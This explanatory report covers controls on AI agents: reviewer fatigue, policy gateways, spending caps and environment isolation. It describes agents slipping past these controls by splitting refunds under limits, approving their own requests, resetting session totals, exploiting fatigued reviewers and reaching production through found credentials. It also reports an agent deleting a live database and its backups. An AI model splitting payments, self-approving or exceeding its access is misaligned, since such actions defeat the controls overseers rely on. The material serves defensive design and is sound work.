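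The retailer could instead review some refunds at random, so that no amount is safe for a fraudster. Srivastava gives the detection rate above which cheating stops being worthwhile for someone who cares only about average gain. This rate is the difference between the gains from cheating and honesty, divided by the sum of the gain from cheating and the penalty. A customer who would gain $1,200 by fraud and nothing by honesty, and who would lose an account worth $300 if caught, is deterred only when the detection rate is above 80%. Reviewing one refund in ten with an 80% catch rate detects 8% of frauds. At that rate, deterring this customer would take a penalty of more than $13,800. For most retailers, it would be more practical to restrict how much the agent can pay and to which card.

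### Reviewers with limited time

A team can review only so many requests in a day, so time spent on one leaves less for the others, which the discussion so far has ignored. In Srivastava's worked scenario, which uses invented figures, reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. One refund in a hundred is unsafe, each unsafe refund that gets through costs $200, and the company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year.

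At 300 refunds a day, the company would lose $219,000 a year without review, which is within its limit, so a pilot on that scale would seem safe. At 1,644 refunds a day, the loss without review would be about $1.2 million, and the company would have to stop 75% of unsafe refunds to stay within the limit. Reviewers checking 600 refunds a day at random would stop only 31% of the unsafe ones. If every refund required approval, the queue would grow by 1,044 a day.

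*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an escalation rate, the share of actions an agent's software sends to people for approval, does not define a policy until someone converts it into an expected number of cases. A 10% rate may be easy for one team to handle and impossible for another.

### Reviewers who tire

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds fatigue. In this model, the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

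**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%, where it stays. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents and hand-labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The set is deliberately difficult, with 54 ambiguous actions, such as deploying to staging, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as a delete command hidden in encoded text. A software guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the others. Actions below a chosen score run immediately, and the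 rest go to the reviewer.

A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways. The guard may let it run, or the guard may escalate it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan tried every possible cutoff for reviewers of three capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through when the guard escalates everything |
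|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, when reviewers tire, escalating everything lets through more dangerous actions than escalating at the best rate. But when Turan assumed a perfect reviewer, unaffected by fatigue, and treated letting a blockable action run as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

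In these results, reviewer capacity matters more than the choice of cutoff. For a reviewer who can handle 10 requests, the best cutoff reduces the danger that gets through from 69% to 56%. Raising capacity to 50 while still escalating everything reduces it to 39%. A company that believes the model should probably hire more reviewers or shorten their shifts before spending much time tuning the guard.

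An attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker sends about 100. By about 250, the two policies are equally weak. The second policy forces the attacker to send more harmless actions, which might reveal the attack.

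All of these percentages depend on which actions count as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the set in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because a language model played all three roles, these results don't show how often real reviewers would disagree. They do suggest that a company should write down what its reviewers ought to reject before it measures how often they reject it.

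### Earlier theories of deferring to people

Turan does not claim that any of these mechanisms is new. Letting software decline a decision goes back at least to Chow's reject option, published in 1970 for pattern recognition. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a choice between two answers. If declining costs one fifth as much as an error, the software answers only when its estimated probability of being correct is above 80%.

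*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities it uses are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The retailer could likewise set one threshold for damaged goods and another for parcels that customers say never arrived, since the error rates probably differ.

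Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every case the software declines, whoever reviews it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the reviewer's own expected error, an approach they call learning to defer. They prove that the fixed-penalty method is the special case in which the reviewer performs equally well on every case. They give the example of a program that is poor at recognizing an unpigmented type of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at it, the program should make the diagnosis itself. In the break-even formula, d should therefore vary with the type of case, since a supervisor may be good at spotting a duplicate refund but very bad at telling whether a photograph of a dent is genuine.

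With several reviewers, the best one would receive every case unless workloads were limited. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each reviewer's capacity. In simulated fraud detection with nine artificial analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. For the retailer, this means a fixed threshold wastes reviews on busy days. If 80 refunds exceed $1,250 and the supervisor has time for 50, the supervisor should get the 50 where a review would save the most.

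*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that, unlike DeCCaF, accounts for reviewers getting tired. It models a reviewer's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up, peaking, and then falling along an S-shaped curve. FALCON counts the cases a reviewer has handled and learns which later cases are still worth sending. On images in 100 categories, it averaged 74.0% accuracy across different divisions of work between person and machine, against 71.0% for the best earlier method. When the simulated reviewers stayed sharp, however, sharing the work between person and machine gave no advantage over leaving it all to one of them.

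### Does escalating less really make a company safer?

Turan says that the best escalation rate falls below 100% because of the assumed fatigue curve, and that only a study of real reviewers could confirm it. A reviewer who never tired would miss the fewest dangerous actions by checking everything. Trust in the result should therefore depend on how quickly real reviewers become less accurate as they tire.

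Zhang and colleagues compare their simulated reviewers with radiologists in an older study, whose correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. That decline is much slower than Turan's, in which a reviewer with a capacity of 25 falls from 100% to 20% in 65 requests.

The difference is large enough to overturn the result. Suppose the performance of a reviewer of Turan's 125 actions declined linearly at the radiologists' rate, and the unsafe actions were spread evenly through the set. If all 125 were escalated, the reviewer would let through about 30% of the 83 unsafe actions. If a perfect guard escalated 64% of the actions, or 80, all of them unsafe, about the same share would get through. A real guard would include some safe actions among the 80, so more unsafe actions would get through than if everything were escalated.

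This calculation has a weakness, because two thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous. In ordinary work, perhaps one action in a hundred is wrong, so a guard could spare the reviewer many harmless requests for each dangerous one it missed. Escalating less might therefore help even a reviewer who tires slowly. Mammograms are also a doubtful stand-in for approval prompts, because radiologists are trained to look for something, unlike an engineer who wants to finish a task.

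Other work supports the concern about fatigue but does not establish the shape of the curve. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that approval rates for agent-written code rose among repeat reviewers, though this may be because the code improved. In a simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, and that reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones were the important ones.

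A company can measure how a reviewer's catch rate changes over a shift by planting bad requests early and late in it. The break-even formula is a reasonable guide to the threshold if the catch rate holds steady. If the rate drops sharply after 40 requests, the company should stop sending that reviewer requests at about 40. Waiting for an incident is a worse test, because reviewers can be overloaded for a long time before any failure gets past them, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns.

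## Enforcing limits outside the model, and totals that escape them

A threshold only works if software checks each call against it. The retailer could put its refund limit in the model's instructions, in the host's code, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the payment system that receives the call. The further the limit is from the model, the more failures it can withstand. Even a limit that never fails applies to each refund separately, so the agent can still pay out a large total in small refunds.

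### Four places for a limit

A limit in the prompt works only if the model follows it. If the host's code compares the amount with the limit before sending the call, nothing the model writes can override that check. But a developer may add a second way to issue refunds and forget the check, or another team may build an agent that uses the same payment system without it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* acknowledges that checks in agent or tool code are more robust than prompts, but says they become hard to audit once they are spread over many tools and services.

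A gateway puts the checks in one place. In AgentCore, AWS's product for running agents, the gateway receives each tool call and uses a policy engine to decide whether to allow it. The engine became generally available on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway also removes any tool that the rules would always deny from the agent's list, so the model never sees it.

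In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker (2026) compares this arrangement to a box with a single hole. Brooker works on the product at AWS, but the argument doesn't depend on whose gateway a company buys. The agent can't get around the gateway because the system it runs in blocks its network traffic to anywhere else. This blocking matters as much as the rules do, because without it, an agent that runs on an engineer's laptop and finds a payment key in a file can make calls without going through the gateway.

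A limit in the receiving system still works even then, because the payment has to arrive there whatever route it takes. The bank or card issuer also sees payments from all the company's agents together, but it usually knows less about each one. It can tell that $640 is leaving the account, but not which dishwasher the money is for or whether the customer has returned it.

| Where the limit sits | It still works when | It fails when |
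|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model follows its instructions | A message or a confusing task leads the model to break the rule |
| Host's code | The model breaks the rule | The code has a bug, or another agent uses the tool without the check |
| Gateway | The model breaks the rule, or the host's code has a bug | A call reaches the tool by another route |
| Receiving system | A call goes around the gateway | The money can leave through another account |

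All four fail if the number is wrong. The retailer would do best to use at least two of them, with a tight limit at the gateway, where the rule can depend on the user and the tool, and a looser one at the payment system in case the gateway fails.

### Signed spending mandates

Most payment systems assume that a person initiated the payment. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give the receiving side something better to check. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The launch version used three kinds of signed record, called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two: a checkout mandate covering what the agent may buy and a payment mandate covering the payment itself.

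Suppose a manager at the retailer wants an agent to buy ten office chairs for no more than $1,000 in total, and does not want to watch it shop. Under AP2, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. They contain the manager's conditions but no particular order.
2. The manager reads and signs them on a trusted surface, an interface that no language model may operate.
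3. The agent chooses the chairs, and the merchant sends back a signed copy of the order.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, which apply to that order alone.
5. The credential provider, the firm that supplies the payment details, compares the closed payment mandate with the manager's conditions before it releases anything.
6. The merchant confirms that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the conditions, and then starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor must also verify that the payment credential covers this order.

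The closed mandates include a hash of the order, a short string computed from its contents. If the agent changed the price or swapped the chairs for a television, the hash would no longer match. The protocol requires deterministic code for all of these checks, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to shoppers. When the manager is present, they see the finished order and sign the closed mandates themselves.

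The open mandates are the weak point, because an agent could present the same $1,000 mandate to five merchants and spend $5,000. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But the specification relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, and elsewhere it treats that agent as a potential attacker. A careful credential provider would therefore keep its own record of mandates already used. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which at least shortens the time for misuse.

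AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles, which is convenient but would leave that company checking its own work. The current version does not cover cases where an agent passes a mandate to another agent.

### A refund rule, part by part

AP2 deals with purchases, so the retailer's refunds need a rule of their own. AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for deciding who may do what. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a refund rule for an employee called John:

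| Part of the rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| `permit` | Makes this a rule that allows calls |
| `principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser` | Requires a caller who has signed in through OAuth, a common standard for granting access |
| `action == …"RefundTool__process_refund"` | Applies the rule to the refund tool and no other |
| `resource == …gateway/refund-gateway` | Applies it at one particular gateway |
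| `principal.getTag("username") == "John"` | Requires the username in the sign-in token to be John |
| `context.input.amount < 500` | Requires the amount in the call to be below 500 |

The engine denies any call that no rule permits. This default isn't in the table because nobody has to write it. John's agent, for example, can't delete an order until somebody writes a rule allowing it.

The username comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, as AWS points out, but the model itself supplies the amount. Letting the model supply the amount is safe because the engine checks the same number that the payment system will receive. It would not be safe for a field such as "reason: damaged in transit", which the model could fill in with anything.

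Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override every `permit`, so the retailer could enforce its $2,000 hard limit by forbidding any larger refund. In an emergency, one `forbid` rule with no conditions stops every tool call through the gateway, as AWS shows elsewhere in its documentation.

A request needs to satisfy only one of two `permit` rules, however. Suppose the retailer permits refunds below $500, and someone adds a rule that permits refunds within 90 days of the order, intending to restrict refunds further. The engine then allows a $5,000 refund on a week-old order because it satisfies the new rule. To apply the 90-day limit to every refund, the retailer has to forbid refunds after 90 days or put both conditions in one rule.

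The engine can only allow or deny a request. It can't queue the dishwasher refund for the supervisor, so other software must request approval and then resubmit the refund. Some rule languages include the approval step. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) presents one in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The response to a transaction above a set amount can be to ask the user to confirm it.

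### When the words and the code differ

AWS introduces John's rule as limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but the code allows only amounts below 500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. The explanation under the code correctly gives the limit as "less than $500". AWS also uses "less than" in its guide to generating rules from plain English, where the wording matches the code.

This mistake does little harm. If a customer returns a $500 television and the engine wrongly denies the refund, an employee pays it by hand and probably reports the problem. If the engine wrongly approved a refund, the mistake would be harder to find, because customers don't complain about refunds that go through.

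The number 500 has no currency or unit either. If the refund tool takes amounts in cents, as many payment systems do, the limit is $5. If a retailer wrote 50000 to mean $500 in cents and a developer later switched the tool to whole dollars, the limit would become $50,000 without any change to the rule.

AWS's Cedar Analysis tool checks rules for logical errors by turning each one into a mathematical formula. It can find a rule that never allows anything, such as one requiring a customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In AWS's example, a rule for bulk discounts makes an exception for limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The edit looks stricter because it adds a condition, but it allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked.

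This analysis can't determine whether the retailer meant "below 500" or "500 or below", because both rules are consistent. Somebody has to test the boundary by requesting refunds of $499.99, $500 and $500.01 and comparing the results with the written policy.

### Small refunds that add up

Suppose the rule is correct and the engine enforces it every time. A fault in the agent, or a customer who has found a trick that works, causes the agent to issue 60 refunds an hour, each for $499.99. Nobody notices for eight hours. By then the agent has paid out $239,995 in 480 refunds, all within the limit.

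The most an agent can lose is the limit per action, times the number of actions an hour, times the hours until someone stops it. The retailer can reduce any of these, or it can limit the total directly with a cumulative cap:

| Change the retailer makes | Most the agent can pay out in the eight hours |
|---|---|
| None | About $240,000 |
| Lower the limit per refund from $500 to $100 | $48,000 |
| Allow only 10 refunds an hour | $40,000 |
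| Notice and stop the agent after 30 minutes | $15,000 |
| Add a cumulative cap of $5,000 a day | $5,000 |

Only the cap limits the total regardless of how fast the agent works or how soon somebody looks. At $499.99 per refund, the agent would reach the cap after ten refunds, which would take ten minutes.

A cap can also block legitimate refunds. If the agent normally refunds about $3,000 a day, a $5,000 cap leaves some room, but after a product recall the agent would reach it by mid-morning. Someone needs the authority to raise the cap, and that person should find out why the total is high before doing so. A malicious customer could also use up the cap to keep others from getting their money.

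Brooker also suggests allowing only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. Brooker argues that these limits let a company reason exactly about how large its refunds can be, whatever trick an attacker tries on the model. This is true for each order, and it prevents a customer from being paid twice for one dishwasher, but the total could still be the value of every order the agent can reach. Cedar alone can't enforce the limit of one refund per order, because it evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. The order system would have to refuse the second refund.

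Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals, together with enforcement while agents run, as the main unsolved gaps in agent authorization.

### Splitting a payment to stay under the limit

People have long adjusted payments to fit under limits, which is why Carbon Revolution forbids its staff to split transactions. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms to invite to bid on public contracts below certain values. They found more contracts just below those values than a smooth distribution would predict. Officials can produce such a cluster by splitting a large contract or by lowering the estimated price of a single one. Adding up related contracts would reveal the splitting but not the lowered estimates.

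An agent could split a payment without intending to evade the limit. If the engine denies a $900 refund, the agent might issue two refunds of $450 to satisfy the customer and finish its task. A limit on each call can't distinguish these from refunds for two separate claims.

For this reason, the retailer should total refunds by order and by customer as well as by agent. It should also total its purchasing agent's payments by supplier. If the agent pays the same new supplier $240 on four consecutive days, the retailer should look at those payments, even though each is below the $250 at which the agent has to notify someone.

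### Rules that look at past actions

To enforce a total, the software needs a record of what the agent has already done. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a rule language that adds such a record to Cedar. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, but Dogwood rules can also set conditions on earlier events, for example that an approval came before a transfer or that the day's transfers total less than $5,000.

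AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes an engine that records three kinds of event: a request when it authorizes a call, a response when the tool completes the call successfully, and an error when it denies a call or the tool fails. One sample rule uses errors to block transfers for three minutes after the engine denies an account look-up in the same session. The retailer could adapt this rule to refunds, so that an agent denied a $900 refund would have to wait three minutes before trying two of $450.

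A spending cap can be exceeded if it counts responses instead of requests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* retells an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. None has finished when the engine checks the others, so a cap that counts responses would allow all three, for a total of $6,000.

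| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Decision if the cap counts completions | Total of requests, with this one | Decision if the cap counts requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

A cap that counts completed transfers lets through $6,000. The two versions of the rule differ by one word and produce the same results when transfers come one after another, so a simple test would not reveal the fault. Agents often send several calls at once, so the fault is likely to appear in live use.

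When the cap counts requests, a transfer that the engine allows but the bank rejects still uses up part of it. An agent that retries during a bank outage could exhaust its budget without moving any money. This is usually better than letting the agent exceed the cap. Card issuers similarly reserve money when a merchant requests authorization, before the payment settles.

### Windows and sessions

A Dogwood total covers a window, AWS's term for a period of fixed length up to the present. One sample rule forbids a transfer if the amounts requested in the last five minutes, including the current request, total $3,000 or more. If each transfer is $1,000, the third one requested within five minutes is denied.

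The agent paying $499.99 a minute would never hit this cap, because even six refunds in a single window would total $2,999.94. It could carry on for all eight hours and pay out the $240,000. Limiting the total loss requires a long window, since a short one limits only bursts of spending.

AgentCore allows time windows of up to 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. It can therefore enforce a daily cap, but a monthly budget has to be enforced elsewhere. The same page lists limits of 25 temporal rules per policy engine and three temporal conditions per rule.

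History is also separate for each session, the series of calls that the agent's software groups under one identifier. If the retailer's agent starts a new session for every customer, the 480 bad refunds are spread over 480 sessions, each with a total of $499.99. A cap of $5,000 per session would stop none of them.

The retailer could put a whole day's refunds into one session, but AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible. The engine handles only one authorization request at a time within a session, so customers would have to wait for one another. The engine also keeps a separate history for each combination of session and user, so two users who give the same session identifier still have separate totals.

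The caller chooses the session identifier. AWS warns that a per-session limit is not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the total by starting a new session. The host should therefore set the identifier where the model and any code it writes can't change it.

AWS's documents disagree on what happens when a call has no identifier. The documentation says the call fails if the engine has any temporal rules, so a faulty host would stop working and somebody would fix it. The post on securing agents says the gateway creates a new identifier with an empty history, so the host would keep running and never reach its cap. A company can find out which is true by sending one call without the identifier.

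An administrator can accidentally reset a total by adding or changing a temporal rule, because AgentCore then ends the active sessions and the new ones start with no history. If the retailer lowered its cap at noon because refunds looked high, the agent could refund the full new amount that afternoon on top of what it had refunded that morning.

For money, a simpler cap is an account that holds only one day's refunds. If the retailer moves $5,000 into it every morning, the agent can't pay out more than that, however many sessions it opens and whether or not its calls go through the gateway. This works only if the account has no overdraft or automatic refill. The gateway's rules are more useful for actions that don't draw on an account, such as sending email or changing records.

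### Approving one exact action

Dogwood can also tie an approval to a particular action. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if, in the previous hour, a person approved the sale of the same number of shares in the same company. This protects against a model that changes its plan after approval, and against an attacker who gets a harmless request approved and then alters it.

The rule as AWS gives it leaves the approval valid after a sale, so the agent could sell 100 shares repeatedly for an hour on a single approval. The approval doesn't specify a price either, so a sale could go through after the market had fallen.

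A separate sample rule limits each approval to one use by allowing a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval. This rule has the same concurrency problem. Two transfers sent together after one approval could both pass, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other. Simply counting requests wouldn't work here, because the current request would count against itself and the engine would deny every transfer. It would be safer to give each approval a unique number and have the payment system accept each number only once.

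None of this helps if the agent can approve its own request. In the share-sale rule, approval is a tool call that must return "approved: true". The agent may call the tool itself, as long as the tool passes the question to a person and returns that person's answer.

The post on securing agents has a similar rule for trades above $25,000, but the rule checks for the word "approved" in the input to the approval tool, which the caller writes. If the agent can call that tool, it can write "approved" itself, and the trade goes ahead with no person involved unless the tool does its own check.

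AgentCore's `count` function can't enforce approval by two people, as in NIST's dual authorization. It counts approvals without checking who gave them, so one person could satisfy the rule by approving twice.

### Seven requirements and their code

The same post lists seven requirements that a compliance team sets for an imaginary private bank's trading agent, and gives code for each. The code, at least as the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE republished it, departs from the requirements in several places:

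| What the bank requires | What the code does |
|---|---|
| The portfolio in a trade must be one that the client's profile lists | Compares profile numbers and never looks at the portfolio |
| Trades in one session may not exceed $60,000 in total | Adds up a cost field on price look-ups instead of the value of trades |
| An advisor must approve each trade above $25,000 | Accepts any recent approval, whichever trade it was for |
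| The agent may not trade after 15 minutes without contact from the advisor | Permits trades unless the advisor has been in contact within 15 minutes |

The last of these rules reverses the requirement. On its own, it would let the agent trade while the advisor was away and withdraw that permission when the advisor came back.

A larger problem is that all of these are `permit` rules, so a trade has to satisfy only one of them. A $30,000 trade with no approval breaks the approval rule, but the engine still allows it under the rule about fresh prices if the agent looked up a price in the last 30 seconds. The bank couldn't put all its conditions into a single `permit` rule either, because a rule can have only three temporal conditions. It would have to write most of them as `forbid` rules, as AWS does for the spending cap in its documentation.

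The bank in this tutorial is fictional, but the tutorial's mistakes are easy to make and hard to see, even for people who know the product well. Dogwood also offers less help than Cedar in finding them, because the automated analysis that works on Cedar rules does not work on temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

Companies therefore have to find such errors by testing. AgentCore can log a rule's decisions without enforcing them, so a company can see what the rule would have done to a week of real calls. Few of those calls may be ones that should fail, so the company also needs to write test calls that should, and run them where they can't move real money. For the bank, a good first test would be a $30,000 trade with a fresh price and no approval.

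## Why separate environments bound what an agent can affect

A policy engine depends on correct rules, and the private bank's code shows how easy it is to write a wrong one. Separate environments require less foresight, because if an agent cannot reach the live customer table, nobody has to predict which commands would damage it.

### The reachability argument

An agent can change only what it can reach with its credentials and network connections, including any credentials it finds or obtains. If none of these give an agent in development access to production, it cannot change production directly, whether it misunderstands the task, follows a planted instruction or intends harm.

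An engineer can work out an agent's reach in steps:

1. List everything the agent starts with, such as credentials, files, network connections and tools.
2. Add everything that these let it read or change.
3. If the additions include more credentials, or the power to create or request them, add whatever those open.
4. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

The final list of what the agent can affect is its blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also includes services that will act on the agent's behalf, and ends the radius wherever the agent needs a new authorization decision. An approval gate therefore limits the blast radius, while a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce it.

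The break-even threshold depended on how often the agent is wrong and how often reviewers notice. The reachability argument uses neither number, so it holds however often the agent is wrong. It does require that the list is complete, since even one omitted password makes the conclusion false, and that the isolating software works.

Computer scientists have reasoned this way for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak the user's data. Total isolation, in which the program cannot call any other program, would be enough, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. His more usable rule, transitivity, was that if a confined program calls one the user doesn't trust, the user must confine that program too. Lampson also observed that confinement depends on the conditions under which a program runs, not on how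 it was written. This suits agents, because nobody can inspect a language model and certify what it will do.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", the 1975 paper that set out least privilege, describes a similar chain for permissions. Finding out whether a user could read a file requires checking whether the user has access now, whether the user may change the file's permissions, and whether the user may change who is allowed to change them.

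Lampson was concerned with leaks, which are harder to prevent than unwanted changes. A program can leak data by encoding it in the bill for its services or in how heavily it loads the machine. But a program needs write access to a database to delete a table, so a company has far fewer paths to block when preventing unwanted changes. Separating environments therefore protects better against damage than against leaks.

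### Five boxes and some arrows

Suppose the retailer has an agent in staging, a staging database, a production database and a backup store. The agent holds one token. What it can damage depends on what the token covers and on what else the agent can read:

| Set-up | Path | What the agent can damage |
|---|---|---|
| The token covers staging only | Agent → token → staging database | The staging database |
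| The token covers the whole cloud account | Agent → token → both databases and the backup store | Everything |
| The token covers staging only, but the agent can read a file with a production key in it | Agent → file → production key → production database | Both databases, and the backups if the key opens them |

In the first set-up, the worst deletion the agent could make would mean an engineer had to rebuild staging. In the second, the agent can delete the live customer table by running a command meant for the practice copy with the wrong database name. It can then delete the backups with the same token. The third set-up looks as safe as the first to anyone who checks only the token.

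Access to a database usually requires a network connection as well as a password. If the production database accepts connections only from the production network, an agent outside that network can't log in even if it reads the password in a file. But a key to the cloud provider's management system often works from any internet connection, and an agent with that key may be able to delete the whole database from outside the production network.

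Agents often run where such keys are within reach. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a coding agent on an engineer's laptop has the same permissions as the engineer, and could find and use stored logins. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same problem with skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts. Many frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, where each skill gets every privilege of the program that hosts it, including access to files that store cloud passwords. Security researchers call this ambient authority, and a company that listed only the tools named in the agent's prompt would miss it.

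*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, which can remain valid for a long time. Only 8.5% use OAuth. The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the protocol, of which 2,117 were valid. An agent inside a company can often also read private files, which the survey did not cover.

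The retailer could check whether the agent can reach production by logging in with the agent's identity, collecting every credential that identity can read, and trying each one on production with a harmless request. Any credential that works gives the agent a way in, but even if they all fail, the agent may be able to read others that the retailer didn't find.

### Six layers to separate

Companies can share or separate several parts of an environment, and one shared part may undo the separation of the others.

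| Layer | What goes wrong if environments share it |
|---|---|
| Data | A test deletion removes live records |
| Credentials | Any key that the agent holds or finds in staging also opens production |
| Network | A production password found in staging works from there |
| Cloud account | An account-wide key opens everything, and heavy testing can use up production's quotas |
| Backups | The error that destroys the data can destroy the means of recovering it |
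| Release pipeline | Code written in development can run with production's credentials |

A cloud account holds a customer's servers, data and permissions, and giving each environment its own account is probably the best place to start. AWS (2025), in a guide to organizing accounts, says that no access is allowed between accounts by default, so somebody has to deliberately create any path between them, rather than remember to block each path as in a single account. Elsewhere AWS calls accounts "a hard boundary" and strongly recommends using them to isolate production from development and test.

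Separate accounts also limit damage that doesn't involve data. AWS applies quotas and request rate limits to each account separately, so an agent stuck in a loop during testing could exhaust the live shop's limits and slow it down only if both were in the same account.

Some companies still run everything in one AWS account. The Scale Factory's *Should You Be Using More Than One AWS Account?* (2021) reports that the consultancy occasionally found this in its reviews of around 400 AWS set-ups. The article attributes it to the hassle of opening another account, which requires verifying an email address and phone number and registering a payment card. Skipping those steps saves an engineer a few minutes, but any agent later given credentials with broad permissions in that account can reach production.

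AWS's *Review Test and Production Environments Solution* recommends a dedicated private network for each environment. An agent that finds the password to a database in another environment then can't connect to it, because it has no network route there.

Backups need stricter protection than the data itself because the company relies on them if the other layers fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case in which an agent deleted production and then the backup, using a credential that both systems accepted. It recommends that no credential available to an agent be able to delete, rewrite or replace recovery material, or shorten its retention period. The retention period is easy to overlook, but an agent that cuts it from 30 days to one may wipe out 29 days of backups without issuing a delete command.

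The release pipeline is the software that builds new versions of a program and installs them in production. It needs production credentials, so an agent that can edit the pipeline's instructions may be able to use those credentials without seeing them. AWS's *Appendix A* advises running deployment from its own accounts, isolated from test and production. The retailer should also prevent its coding agent from changing the pipeline's instructions without review.

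### Why a label provides no boundary

Naming a database "staging" doesn't change who can write to it. In *Development Database?*, a thread on the forum of the app-building platform Replit, a user noticed that a database holding live data from real users was now labeled "Development Database" in the database pane. Another user explained that this was a change to the interface, ahead of a planned split into two databases. Until the split, an agent that relied on the label could have treated real records as test data and deleted them.

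Labels can also wrongly mark a development environment as production. Replit warns that a setting called `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` can have the value "production" in a workspace that uses the development database, because the setting describes Replit's own platform. An agent that relied on it would be needlessly cautious, which is safer than mistaking production for development.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how older versions of Prisma, a database tool, used a scratch database to plan changes and erased it without asking at the start of every run. If a developer pasted the production address into the field for the scratch database, planning a change would wipe the live data while the developer and the agent both acted as if they were working on a disposable copy.

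Prisma's new version needs no scratch database. It also records which version of the structure each database has and refuses a change planned for a different version. Madden says this stops a change sent to the wrong address. However, the rule as described would not stop one when staging and production have the same structure, as they often will just after a release. The check is still much better than a label because it depends on the actual state of the database. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the database credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

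An agent's belief about which environment it is in, like a label, may affect what the agent tries to do, but the credential determines what happens. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes giving every run a signed, machine-readable list of permitted targets and actions. It also proposes sending a run to review if there is any doubt about whether a target is simulated. Review would help when an agent is unsure, but the list of targets matters more because an agent that is confidently wrong has no doubt to report.

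### Replit's two databases

Replit began separating development from production after its agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. Replit's agent can now edit the development database but not the production one, which it can read through a read-only replica that Replit keeps up to date. The `DATABASE_URL` setting holds a different address in the published app than in the development workspace.

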